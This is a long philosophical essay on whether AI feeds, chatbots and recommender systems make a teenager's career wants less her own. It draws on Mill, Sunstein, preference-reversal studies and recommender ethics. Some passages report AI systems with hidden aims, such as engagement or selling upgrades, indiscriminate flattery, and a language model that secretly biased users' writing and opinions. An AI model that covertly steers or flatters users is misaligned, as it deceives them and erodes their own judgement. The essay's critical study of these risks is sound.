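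She can read every word the chatbot writes, but she can't see the aim behind them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies manipulative conversations with AI, contrasts a system's stated intent, such as helping or informing, with hidden intents such as selling an upgrade, keeping the user talking or steering her to an outcome. She can at least check the chatbot's reasons. If it tells her that one course has a better placement scheme, that is as good a reason as it would be coming from anyone else.

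Praise is different. "You have an eye for design" is evidence only if the chatbot would have said something else about worse posters. If Mira discovered that it praises nearly everyone's work, the remark would lose its force. This kind of flattery works only while it is hidden, whereas an honest compliment would still carry weight if Mira knew how the chatbot gives praise. The chatbot may therefore fail Colburn's test on a point where much of the feed passes.

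It also matters whose aims the influence serves. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) is especially concerned with covert steering that is likely to favour the AI, its designers or a third party over the user. Its example is a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement, which might not mention the risks of too much exercise or might exploit a user's worries about her body. The company behind Mira's feed gains when she watches, but it has no stake in whether she becomes a designer or a nurse. A design college that paid to promote the clips would have a stake in that choice. Still, good aims don't excuse the method, even if Beth's dean sincerely believes that philosophy would make her happier.

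### Shifts in one part of life

AI systems may also change people's values without anyone intending it. In presenting cases of inauthentic decisions, Karlan takes for granted the values a person holds when she decides. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, ask how she came to hold those values. They propose as a minimum condition that a person must in principle be able to become aware that her values have shifted, since otherwise she can't judge whether the shift fits who she is.

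Buijsman and colleagues also argue that such shifts can be confined to one area of skill or activity. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system every day could lose autonomy in diagnosis and keep it everywhere else. Mira might absorb from a chatbot an idea of what makes a career worthwhile without changing how she judges friends or politics. Some of these losses don't matter much. A programmer who can no longer write certain code unaided may be better at achieving what she wants. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about changes in values, because people can often recover a skill by practising without the system, whereas someone whose values have changed may see nothing to repair.

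Their main evidence comes from an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. People wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that secretly favoured one side. They were more likely than a control group to argue for that side and to agree with it when asked afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% noticed when it contradicted their opinion. In another study, by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making more errors after the researchers took it away.

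These results show that a tool can keep influencing people after they stop using it, without their noticing. They are weaker evidence that anyone's values changed. One study measured an opinion and the other measured errors, both soon afterwards, and Buijsman and colleagues only hypothesize that such shifts build up over years. Participants who didn't notice the bias could still have understood it if someone had told them, so the experiment doesn't show that the influence violated the minimum condition that Buijsman and colleagues set.

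### Every want has outside causes

The obvious objection is the one Frankfurt relied on: if outside causes disqualify a want, nobody has any wants of their own.

Nobody discussed here thinks that having outside causes is enough to stop a want from being your own. Richard Pettigrew, in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), grants that nearly all preferences have such causes and says that the mechanism is what counts. He compares two people under unjust pressure. One grew up in a family that punished her for wanting anything for herself, and she has become sincerely self-denying. If she offers a guest an ornament from her shelf, Pettigrew thinks it is still somewhat wrong to take it. The other, Holt, never wanted children and has one only because society and a partner make refusing too costly. While looking after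 the child, Holt comes to see that games that once looked dull and repetitive are how the two of them form a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully effective, because the new preference came from paying attention to parenting itself. The pressure on Holt left room for them to make up their own mind. Punishment leaves little room, and one-sided information leaves room but withholds some of what a person needs to decide.

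Pettigrew wrote about injustice, but his distinction also fits Mira's case well. The four hundred clips she watched mostly showed design's most watchable moments, with little about dull clients or unpaid invoices, while nursing was disappearing from her feed. Making posters for the school play brought her closer to design itself.

Cyr takes the objection further. Everyone starts with a character they did nothing to earn, and he sees no relevant difference between them and Beth on the morning after. If ordinary people can be responsible for what they do, so can she. He proposes that history affects how responsible a person is. Beth is responsible for her work that evening, but less so than Ann, and she could become more responsible by examining and reshaping her new values over time, as children do with theirs. This fits common sense better than a sharp cut-off, but it gives up the claim that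 a bad history alone can make a want entirely foreign.

*Autonomy and History* describes Mikhail Valdman's proposal that origins are irrelevant and a desire becomes one's own when one deliberately decides that it is worth keeping and acting on. The paper rejects both this requirement and the demand for proper origins as too strict, since many perfectly good desires meet neither. *Beyond History* takes up Mele's point that full autonomy also concerns whether a person goes on holding an attitude autonomously and how it influences what she does. A dubious start may therefore matter less with each year that Mira spends testing the want against actual work.

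### The people around her

The tests so far consider only what happens in one person's mind, which critics find too narrow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say the ideal of autonomy ignores relationships and dependence, and most of its defenders reply that autonomy is compatible with both. Relational accounts include these social factors, and Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes two versions. On the causal version, people need certain relationships to develop and use their autonomy. On the constitutive version, a person's social position is part of what her autonomy consists in, so the same thoughts could be autonomous in one setting and not in another.

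Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, require both authentic wants and supportive social circumstances. They imagine a woman raised in an insular religious community whose leaders restrict information and prescribe narrow roles for men and women. As an adult she may have the money to leave and nobody to stop her, but she has absorbed the community's idea of what her options are. They insist that the example is hypothetical and supports no conclusions about real believers. This caution is needed because it is easy to dismiss choices one dislikes as products of a person's circumstances.

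The causal version is enough for Mira's case. A girl who can ask her aunt about night shifts, and show her posters to an art teacher who sometimes says no, has ways to correct what the feed and the chatbot tell her. If she had the same phone but nobody to ask, she would be more exposed to their influence, even if she had watched the same clips.

### Mira's history

Mira's interest in design passes most of these tests. Nursing remained open to her, nobody replaced her values overnight, and she probably wouldn't want to disown the interest if she watched a recording of the winter, though she might well be annoyed about the hours. She was drawn partly by a fair view of the work, which she can state as her own reason. To the extent that the cheerful faces drew her, the want is less hers on Colburn's account, and she would need better reasons to make it hers.

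The chatbot's compliment about her posters is the weakest point in the history. If it helped turn an interest into a plan, and the chatbot would have said much the same to anyone, then her decision rests partly on praise that could not have influenced her if she had known how readily the chatbot gives it. The art teacher's opinion of the posters would give her a reason that doesn't depend on the chatbot.

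## View three: people gain wants of their own by choosing for themselves

On the third view, wanting is a skill that people acquire by making choices and can lose by leaving their choices to others. While the first two views concern whether Mira endorses her wish to study design, or how that wish formed, this one concerns what she has done to become someone who can tell what she wants. A feed or a chatbot could therefore harm her just by choosing for her, even if it never misled or flattered her.

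### Mill's argument from practice

The classic source is the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill grants that customs carry the lessons of earlier lives and that young people should learn them, but he gives three reasons why an adult shouldn't follow a custom merely because it is one. First, the experience behind the custom may have been too narrow, or people may have misread it. Second, the custom may be sound in general but not suit that person. Third, even if it is sound and does suit them, following it only because it is customary leaves their abilities unused. Mill argues that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only in making a choice, and that these abilities grow with use, as muscles do. Someone who just follows custom gets no practice "either in discerning or in desiring what is best."

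Mill thinks desire needs exercise, just as most people accept that judgement does. He complains that those who want people to think for themselves care much less whether people's desires are their own. A person whose desires are not his own, he writes, has no more character than a steam engine. He describes people who ask what others in their position usually do, and never what they would prefer, until it doesn't occur to them to want anything else. By then they have no other want to suppress.

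Mill admits that other people might steer someone along a good path and keep him out of trouble. But he thinks this person still loses something, because what people are like matters as well as what they do. To choose his own plan of life, he would have had to observe, gather material, foresee consequences, decide and keep to his decision. Mill also imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and say prayers. He thinks replacing even the stunted people of his own day with these machines would be a considerable loss.

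This view allows for taking advice. Mill says following custom intelligently is better than following it blindly. By the same standard, Mira could take a chatbot's suggestion and still be choosing for herself, as long as she weighed it.

### Mill's argument from knowledge

In the next chapter Mill defends freedom on other grounds. He argues that others may advise an adult, and even press their advice on him, but that the adult is "the final judge" in matters that concern only himself. People care more about their own well-being than almost anyone else does, and they know their own feelings and circumstances far better. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the person's case.

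A well-informed AI system could weaken this argument. It might hold years of Mira's searches and messages, including things she has forgotten, and base its advice on her instead of on 17-year-olds in general. It would do less to answer Mill's point about motive, since the company behind the system has its own interests. And it wouldn't weaken the argument from practice, because only the person who makes a choice gets practice from it, however good the adviser's information is.

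### Sunstein's Choice Engines

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, builds on the argument from knowledge in *Liberal AI* (2026). He reads Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek as defending freedom of choice on the basis of what choosers know. He proposes "Choice Engines", which recommend one or more options based on people's answers to questions about themselves and their preferences. A laptop buyer, for example, might ask for a price under $1,200, a weight under three pounds and eight hours of battery life.

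Sunstein's case rests partly on evidence that uniform help often reaches the wrong people. In *Brave New World?* (2024) he reports that calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it, and that some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use. A personalised system could help those who need it and leave the rest alone. It could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the short term, by showing a buyer that a car costing $800 more today would save $8,000 over ten years.

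He wants people to stay free to reject the recommendation, because they care about different things. He also warns that Choice Engines may have biases of their own and that self-interested companies could use them to exploit or manipulate people, so he calls for legal safeguards.

### The Cosmos Institute's reply

In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord argues that the greatest danger of a Choice Engine is that it works. (The institute funds and trains technologists interested in philosophy.) He says Sunstein relies on Mill's argument from knowledge and neglects the argument from practice, even though Sunstein remarks that the words of *On Liberty* are epistemic "but the music is romantic."

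McCord imagines a woman who accepts a recommendation engine's advice about which car to buy. She may well get a better car than she would have found alone, but if she never weighed the trade-offs or questioned her own priorities, she got no practice in judging. This hardly matters if she does it once. If she makes every important decision this way for ten years, she can still opt out, but she no longer has the judgement that would make opting out worthwhile. McCord says she has gained "agency", the power to get what she wants, and lost "autonomy", by which he means deciding what to want.

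He also objects to the engine's standard. Choice Engines steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias, so someone has to decide what counts as a bias. Suppose Mira prefers a course near her friends. That might be short-sighted, or it might be a sensible view of what makes three years of study bearable. If the engine treats it as a bias and she goes along, her priorities shift towards those built into the engine, while she feels she is getting clearer about what she wants. McCord calls this "constitutional drift". He expects it to reinforce itself, because the less she practises choosing, the more the engine outperforms her and the more sense it makes to defer to it.

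The objection about bias is a good one, and it holds even if judgement never weakens with disuse. The predicted decline is less certain. The experiments McCord cites measured outcomes such as exam scores and programming speed, and none tested whether people could still tell what they wanted. His argument also assumes that skill in choosing carries over from one kind of choice to another. If autonomy can weaken in one area and survive elsewhere, as Buijsman and colleagues argue, people might let an AI choose their cars for ten years without harming their judgement about careers. Much also depends on how the AI presents its recommendations. Sunstein imagines one engine that ranks three options and explains the ranking, which leaves the buyer something to weigh, and another that only displays "Best For You".

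McCord is less fair in suggesting that Sunstein leaves no place for self-rule. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), Sunstein granted that the value of developing one's own preferences may be a reason to make people choose actively. *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (2014) goes further and allows that even compulsory choosing may be right for this reason, at least where it doesn't lead to more or worse mistakes. So the two men mostly disagree about how much this development matters. Sunstein counts it as one benefit to weigh against the effort of deciding and the harm from mistakes, while McCord thinks it makes the other benefits worth having.

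Sunstein also has a serious reply to defenders of practice. People often decide not to choose, because they are busy, fear a mistake, find the question painful or don't want the responsibility. He argues that making them choose for the good of their character is also paternalistic. He prefers to ask people first whether they want to choose or accept a default, but admits that some would rather not face even that question.

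### Wants that never get the chance to form

Philipp Koralus, the McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI at Oxford, described a similar danger in his keynote at the Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI in January 2026. People get more out of AI when they bring it in higher up their chain of judgement. For example, a broad goal often works better than detailed instructions, and asking the AI for ideas seems an obvious next step. At some point the judgement is no longer theirs, and they have switched on "autocomplete for life". Koralus sees a dilemma, because people who refuse to use AI may become less effective at reaching their goals.

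Koralus's solution is joint inquiry. In a good philosophical conversation, another person's questions may change my view, and the view is still mine. Both of us must be trying to find the truth, since a sophist could ask the same questions for a different purpose. Koralus wonders whether AI systems would need some autonomy of their own to be real partners in such an inquiry.

An assistant might also act before its user has formed a want. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, call this interception. They hold that people's preferences develop through their dealings with other people and things, and that behaviour forms preferences as well as expressing them. An assistant that plans and replies on someone's behalf therefore helps to shape what she will want. If it learns to predict her from her past, it may hold her to her old preferences and make it harder for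 her to notice that she wants something different. If its developers optimise it for engagement, it may exploit the changeability of her wants by eliciting new ones that keep her using it.

Suppose such an assistant had run Mira's calendar since she was 14. It books nursing open days. When a teacher asks for help with posters for the school play, it declines because she keeps that evening for chemistry. Everything it does fits what she has told it, but she loses the chance to try making posters. *The Intercepted Self* is speculative and reports no measurements, but an assistant can cause this kind of loss without manipulation, just by predicting well.

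*Offloading Ourselves* (2026) addresses the broader question of who people become. Brian Boyd wrote it as the founding document of the American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics, a group of 19 scholars and practitioners. It argues that people should better understand who they are and who they hope to become before they ask what to do about AI. Mill had similar priorities when he ranked human beings first among the works that people rightly spend their lives improving.

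### Which choices count as practice

Letting an agent choose between two identical tins of tomatoes does no harm to a person's character. In a footnote, Sunstein takes up the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's distinction between choosing, which people do for reasons, and "picking", which is like tossing a coin. In *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)* (2017), he suggests asking whether people find a choice a burden or a pleasure, and whether it is important to learn from it. Schiller and colleagues separate repetitive tasks, which involve little of the self, from first attempts and one-of-a-kind work.

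As a rough test, then, a choice gives practice in wanting if the answer depends on what the chooser cares about and she later finds out how well it suited her. Mira gets no practice from typing her address into four application forms, but she gets some from deciding how to spend a free Saturday, even though the stakes are low. Her choice of career depends heavily on what she cares about, but she will make it only a few times and the results take years to appear, so she has to practice on smaller choices. This is a problem for the common advice to hand over small decisions and keep the big ones, because someone who followed it completely would face the big ones without practice.

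There is still a good case for handing over chores. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. Sunstein, in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, adds that people have limited mental bandwidth and that forced choices use it up. But delegation doesn't ensure that people turn their freed attention to something better. If an agent filled in Mira's forms, she could spend the evening talking to her aunt about hospital work, or she could spend it on the feed.

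The same Cosmos Institute essay distinguishes tools that extend people's abilities or arrange their options from tools that simulate their judgement or replace it. A chatbot that gives Mira four finished plans simulates judgement. She still decides, but she chooses from its answers instead of working out her own. Autopilot replaces judgement, though the essay points out that pilots still know how to fly and now supervise the system. But pilots learn to fly first, and Mira, as a teenager, would be supervising a kind of decision she has never made.

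### If the adviser were always right

If practice in choosing mattered only because it protects people from bad decisions, people with an adviser who was always right and always available would not need it. Mill would say they still do, because he thinks that developing one's abilities is part of living well. He says that for anyone with a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best simply because it is his own. But many people would rather have a happy marriage than the satisfaction of having found it unaided. Mill's ideal can also turn into contempt for those who live differently. He compares people who let the world choose their plan of life to apes that imitate, and claims that "the whole East" has, properly speaking, no history, because custom rules it.

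A better reply works even for people who don't share Mill's ideal. An adviser can be right about a laptop because the buyer already wants a light one. A career recommendation can be right only if it fits wants that Mira has, and on this view she develops those wants partly by choosing. McCord makes a similar point about Hayek. The knowledge that people bring to a market forms as they act, bear the consequences and adjust, so nobody can collect it beforehand. A perfect forecaster might still predict that Mira would come to love design if she tried it, but she would have to do some designing to love it, not just hear the forecast.

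So choosing for yourself can be worthwhile even when good advice would have led to a better result. This argument is most convincing for young people, who have the most wants still to form, although Mill gives only adults the right to the final say. The two ideas are compatible, since parents can keep a veto over a 14-year-old's plans and still leave her plenty to decide.

### What Mira has practised

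The four hundred clips gave Mira very little practice at choosing, because the feed picked them and she only had to keep watching. Making the posters gave her more, because she had to decide what the play was about and which of two drafts was better, and she then saw the result on the school wall. If she discovered that she cared about getting the lettering right, it was through making those decisions.

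If she told the chatbot what mattered to her and rejected some of its suggestions, she was choosing with help. But if it supplied the criteria and ranked the courses while she just agreed, she got very little practice at choosing, even if the ranking was excellent.

Nursing isn't more her own plan just because it came first. She settled on it at 14, with an aunt in the profession, and it may have been the kind of customary plan that Mill distrusted. Design could be the first plan she has really chosen, even though a feed showed it to her. If she now compared the two for herself and went back to nursing, nursing would be more her own than it was when she was 14.

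## View four: there is often no finished want to protect

On the fourth view, people often have no definite preference until a choice or a question makes them form one, partly from whatever is in front of them at the time. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. Asking whether Mira's wish to study design is really hers assumes that she already had a preference, which the feed either found or overrode. If the fourth view is right, there may have been no fact in November about whether she preferred design to nursing.

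### A ranking that flips with the question

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets such as this one:

- **Bet A:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Bet B:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

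Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. If both answers came from one stored ranking, a student who chose A would also have asked more for A. On average, students priced the safer bets 7 cents below what they were worth and the riskier ones $3.56 above. For this pair, that would mean about $3.88 for A and $7.50 for B. Students who reversed had reported preferences just as strong as those of students who didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

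Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people think differently in the two tasks. When people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds, but not by enough. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the odds influence them more. When the researchers asked other students for the most they would pay to play each bet, the overpricing largely disappeared and fewer students reversed their preferences.

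The effect also appears when gamblers bet their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment at a casino in Las Vegas, where seven of the 44 players who finished a game were professional dealers. Players chose the safer of two favourable bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they later put a higher price on the safer one only 10% of the time.

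These experiments show that at least one of the two answers doesn't simply report a stored ranking, but people may still have one. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets of nearly equal value, and nobody would expect such reversals between winning $4 and losing $4. In 1972 they wrote that a person's shortcuts may "do an injustice to his underlying system of values", which suggests that there is such a system. The argument for construction is therefore strongest where the options are close and hard to compare, as two careers may be for a 17-year-old.

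### Liking what you chose

Choosing may also change people's preferences. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced an experiment in which people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who has turned down an attractive item can relieve the discomfort by deciding it wasn't so attractive.

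Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that this pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Psychologists had taken it for half a century as proof that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen imagine Beth, who ranks fifteen flavours of ice cream and puts Rocky Road seventh and chocolate chip ninth. When offered a choice between the two, she picks chocolate chip. Rankings measure taste only roughly, so her choice suggests that she already liked chocolate chip more than her ranking indicated. She will probably rank it higher next time, even if her taste hasn't changed.

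To test this, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Some students chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, and others chose after it. Even in the second group, the print a student later chose tended to rise in the second ranking and the other tended to fall. The choice couldn't have caused these shifts because it came after them.

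Researchers have since disputed how much of the effect is real. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that a proof Chen and Risen gave for their argument is incorrect, though they grant that a qualified version can be recovered. The experiment with the prints doesn't depend on the proof. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled four studies that had corrected the flaw and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 that an earlier review had reported. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40. So choosing seems to change preferences, but by less than psychologists once thought.

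One of the corrected studies is relevant to delegation. As Izuma and Murayama describe it, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown strings of nonsense. Afterwards they liked the destinations they thought they had chosen more than before, but showed no such change when a computer had made the choice. The result is statistically weak, and liking a holiday destination slightly more is very different from settling on a career. Still, it suggests that Mira might come to like a course more because she had picked it herself, but might not if an AI agent had picked it for her.

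### Chater's flat mind

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes much further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people have no hidden depths to consult, whether by introspection, therapy or brain scanning. On his account, the brain improvises beliefs and desires moment by moment, and people mistake the improvisation for a report on something that was already there. He compares this to vision. At any moment people see only a small part of a room clearly, but the whole room seems detailed because they can look at any part of it as soon as they wonder about it. In the same way, Mira may feel she has a store of preferences because she can produce one whenever somebody asks.

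Chater thinks people's improvisations draw on memories of earlier ones, much as judges follow precedent, and that this gives each person a recognisable character. But if the precedents are steady enough, it is unclear what he is denying. Mira has dreaded night shifts for years, and the dread affects her plans whenever the subject comes up. She wants to avoid night shifts in the ordinary sense of "want", even if her brain has to produce the feeling afresh each time.

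A more moderate position fits the evidence better. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research from psychology, economics and sociology and concludes that wants of every kind can change, from passing urges to values, although values such as security and benevolence are relatively persistent. It also reports that making a choice changes a person's preferences most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. So Mira may have had a lasting wish to be useful but no settled preference between the two courses.

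Even this moderate position is awkward for Frankfurt's account. If how someone asks a question helps shape the answer, it may also shape the answer to "Do you want to be moved by this desire?" Mira might endorse her interest in design when a friend asks whether she loves it, but doubt it when her father asks whether she would give up nursing for it.

### Tastes that people have to discover

Economists have another explanation for unsteady preferences, which is that people have definite tastes but don't yet know what they are. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, built a mathematical model of how people find out. With two features, a person's enjoyment of an experience is

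u = α + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + ε

Here α is a baseline, x₁ and x₂ are how much of each feature the experience contains, and β₁ and β₂ are how much the person truly likes each feature. ε captures chance influences, such as a bad mood. The person's tastes, the β values, never change, but she doesn't know them. She estimates them from everything she has tried and revises the estimates whenever an experience turns out better or worse than she expected.

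Suppose every design clip Mira sees combines lettering with a lively studio full of friends, and she gets 6 points of enjoyment from each. This example leaves out the baseline and chance for now. The table shows three sets of tastes she might have, with invented numbers.

| Experience | Mostly likes lettering (5 + 1) | Likes both equally (3 + 3) | Mostly likes the company (1 + 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
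| Clip with both | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lettering alone | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company alone | 1 | 3 | 5 |

She can't tell from the clips which column she is in, because all three predict the same enjoyment. If she is in the first column but believes she is in the second, every clip gives her exactly the 6 points she expects, so she never has reason to change her mind. After four hundred clips she is very sure of the total but still doesn't know how it divides. This matters if she takes a job lettering alone in a back room.

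An evening of lettering by herself would start to separate the two. But once the model includes chance again, her estimate of how much she likes lettering would be only as reliable as the evidence from that one evening, despite the four hundred clips. If she had instead encountered each feature separately 200 times, the variance of the estimate (a measure of its uncertainty) would be 200 times smaller.

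Della Lena and colleagues prove more general versions of these points. People learn their tastes fully only if their experiences keep varying in every direction, and they learn fastest by trying one thing at a time. A provider that knows nothing about a customer's tastes can best slow her learning by giving her more of the combinations she has met most often. Recommender systems tend to do something similar when they favour what is popular.

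The model produces the kind of shifting, inconsistent evaluations that psychologists attribute to construction, so inconsistency alone doesn't show which explanation is right. But the model assumes fixed tastes, so it can't show that people have them. It also has trouble explaining the original bets. The students hadn't played any of them between choosing and pricing, so only the question had changed, not what they knew about how much they liked each bet. Construction is the better explanation for those bets, while discovery seems more plausible for work, where people are often surprised by what they enjoy once they do it.

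Mira's feed is also limited because it only lets her watch design, whereas people in the model learn by consuming the thing itself. After a winter of clips, she has good evidence that she likes watching people draw letters, but much less that she would like to draw them.

### What a feed can claim to serve

These findings weaken the standard defence of recommender systems, which is that they serve people's preferences. Khosrowi and Beck classify this as an argument about welfare, since it assumes that people are better off when their preferences are satisfied. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories which decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. In the case of the students' bets, for example, a system that learned from their choices would offer them A, while one that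 learned from their prices would offer them B. Both systems would have read their data correctly, and either could be described as serving the students' preferences.

Testing a recommender doesn't remove the problem. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes the dominant method, which scores a recommender by how well it predicts what users do and treats their behavior as the true measure of their satisfaction. But a prediction can help cause the behavior it predicts. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, call a system performative when its predictions steer the world towards some outcomes rather than others. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains that later data then depend partly on the model.

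Suppose the feed predicts in December that Mira will like design clips, so it shows her hundreds, and by March she likes them because they have become familiar. The prediction came true, but a prediction that she would like cooking or marathon clips might have come true in the same way if the feed had started with those. The company would see high accuracy in each case, but couldn't tell from it whether the system had found a taste or created one.

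Feeds may still be able to serve people. If Mira has tastes to discover, a feed that deliberately varied what it showed her could help her discover them, and the company could then more justifiably claim to serve her preferences. Khosrowi and Beck want researchers to build a better foundation and outline a programme for doing so.

### Who builds the preference

People whose preferences are still forming are easier to influence than people who already know what they want, so the worry about AI remains even when there is no finished preference to corrupt. If Mira is still working out how she ranks the two courses, it matters who helps her, which options she has to work with, and who gains from the result.

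A chatbot helps to build a want just by choosing what to ask, even when its questions are honest. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested in 1972 that people give extra weight to whatever matches the form of the answer. For example, they expected a used-car buyer who has to name a price to rely too much on the asking price and too little on the car's condition. If they are right, Mira will care more about pay when a chatbot asks what salary would tempt her into each job than when it asks how she would like to spend a Tuesday.

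The range of options matters because people can't compare options they don't see. Once nursing had dropped out of Mira's feed, the feed could influence her choice without bypassing her reasoning, since she could have reasoned perfectly well about everything it showed her.

Della Lena and colleagues show that a company can profit either from preserving a customer's mistaken view of a product or from correcting it. In their model, a monopolist who knows a customer's tastes will keep her attached to a product she overrates if that pays best, but will help her discover one she underrates if that would be more profitable. In their examples, Microsoft limited people's experience of rival browsers by building Internet Explorer into Windows, but it also sold Word together with Excel, which introduced people to a program that many of them had undervalued. Both times, the company served its customers'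 interests only where they happened to match its own. A company also needs enough influence to do this, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) proposes measuring a firm's power by how strongly its predictions change what happens.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that AI developers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets and take responsibility for how their systems change them. They argue that shaping preferences can't be wrong in itself, since schools and public health bodies already do it on purpose. They want the resulting changes to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and to leave people more capable. These criteria are reasonable, but they bring back much of the first two views. Someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation, and whether a person endorses a change can still depend on how they are asked. Treating preferences as constructed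 doesn't solve those problems, but it does shift attention from whether Mira's want is authentic to how fairly others treat her while she forms it.

### Mira's unfinished preference

Chater would say that in November Mira had no hidden wish to be a designer or a nurse. She had announced the nursing plan at 14 and repeated it until it felt like a fact about her. If she now says she has always been a visual person, she is improvising again, this time from the posters and the clips.

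That seems too sweeping, because she already dreaded night shifts and wanted to be useful before the feed changed, and either feeling could count for or against each course. But she had probably never compared the two courses before spring, so there was no earlier ranking for the feed to distort. She formed one from clips that showed the pleasant side of design, a compliment from a chatbot, some posters for a school play and almost no recent information about nursing.

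On this view her preference for design is real, but she formed it from a poor selection of material, most of it supplied by a company that wanted her to keep watching. She can still improve that selection by spending a week in a print shop and a week on a ward, trying parts of each job that the clips bundled together or left out. If she still preferred design afterwards, whether asked which course she wanted or which she could bear to give up, her preference would be about as settled as most people's are when they choose a career.

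## View five: AI advice can help people find out what they want

On the fifth view, people often discover what they want through other people's suggestions, and AI systems can make useful suggestions too. Perhaps nobody around Mira had ever thought to suggest design to her. A feed that introduced her to it, or a chatbot that asked what she had enjoyed about making posters, might have shown her something true about herself. Much of this hope depends on systems that don't exist yet. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), for example, describes possible feeds trained to show people what they would endorse in the long run rather than what holds their attention today.

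### Learning about yourself from a feed

Brown argues that introspection is only one way to gain self-knowledge, because friends and relatives often see things that a person misses. He imagines a proud son who wants to be an oncologist. His mother asks how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month, and he may learn more about himself from her question than from an evening spent thinking alone.

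Brown thinks feeds can prompt the same kind of reflection. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". She worked this out herself by asking why she was seeing these recommendations. Feeds also draw on behaviour that people might never mention to a sister or a best friend, so they can provide information that friends don't have.

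The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who ask algorithms about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. His example is Amazon's Halo, a health band that predicted its wearers' emotions from their tone of voice. It would be odd for a man to give his band's prediction as his reason for saying he is angry. Brown replies that this objection applies only to people who accept a prediction without thinking. House treated her recommendations as a reason to ask a question that no algorithm could have answered for her.

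Brown is more worried that people will misjudge why their feeds show them certain posts. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she has been behaving like a conservative, so she limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the system may have shown her the posts because of the part of London she lives in, in which case she is trying to suppress a conservative side she doesn't have. Mira would make a similar mistake if she took the four hundred clips as proof of a hidden talent, when the feed showed them only because girls her age tend to watch them to the end.

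Brown therefore wants feeds to include an explanation of what "similar users" means, although he admits this is technically difficult for the most complex systems. He also wants people to have more control over their feeds, but he sees a drawback, because House would probably never have come across the playlist if she had received only what she asked for. He suggests that a feed could show people which group's tastes they seem to share and let them say whether they want more of the same.

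### How companions shape a self-image

A chatbot can tell people directly what they are like. Leuenberger's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* is about chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Replika, one of the most popular, passed 40 million users in 2025. Someone whose friends laugh at her jokes may come to think of herself as funny, and a chatbot's replies can influence her self-image in much the same way.

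Leuenberger, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, argues that because a conversation with an AI is always about the user, it can work like a diary and bring out inconsistencies in how users think of themselves. In her view, users can also try out a version of themselves that they would be embarrassed to show anyone else.

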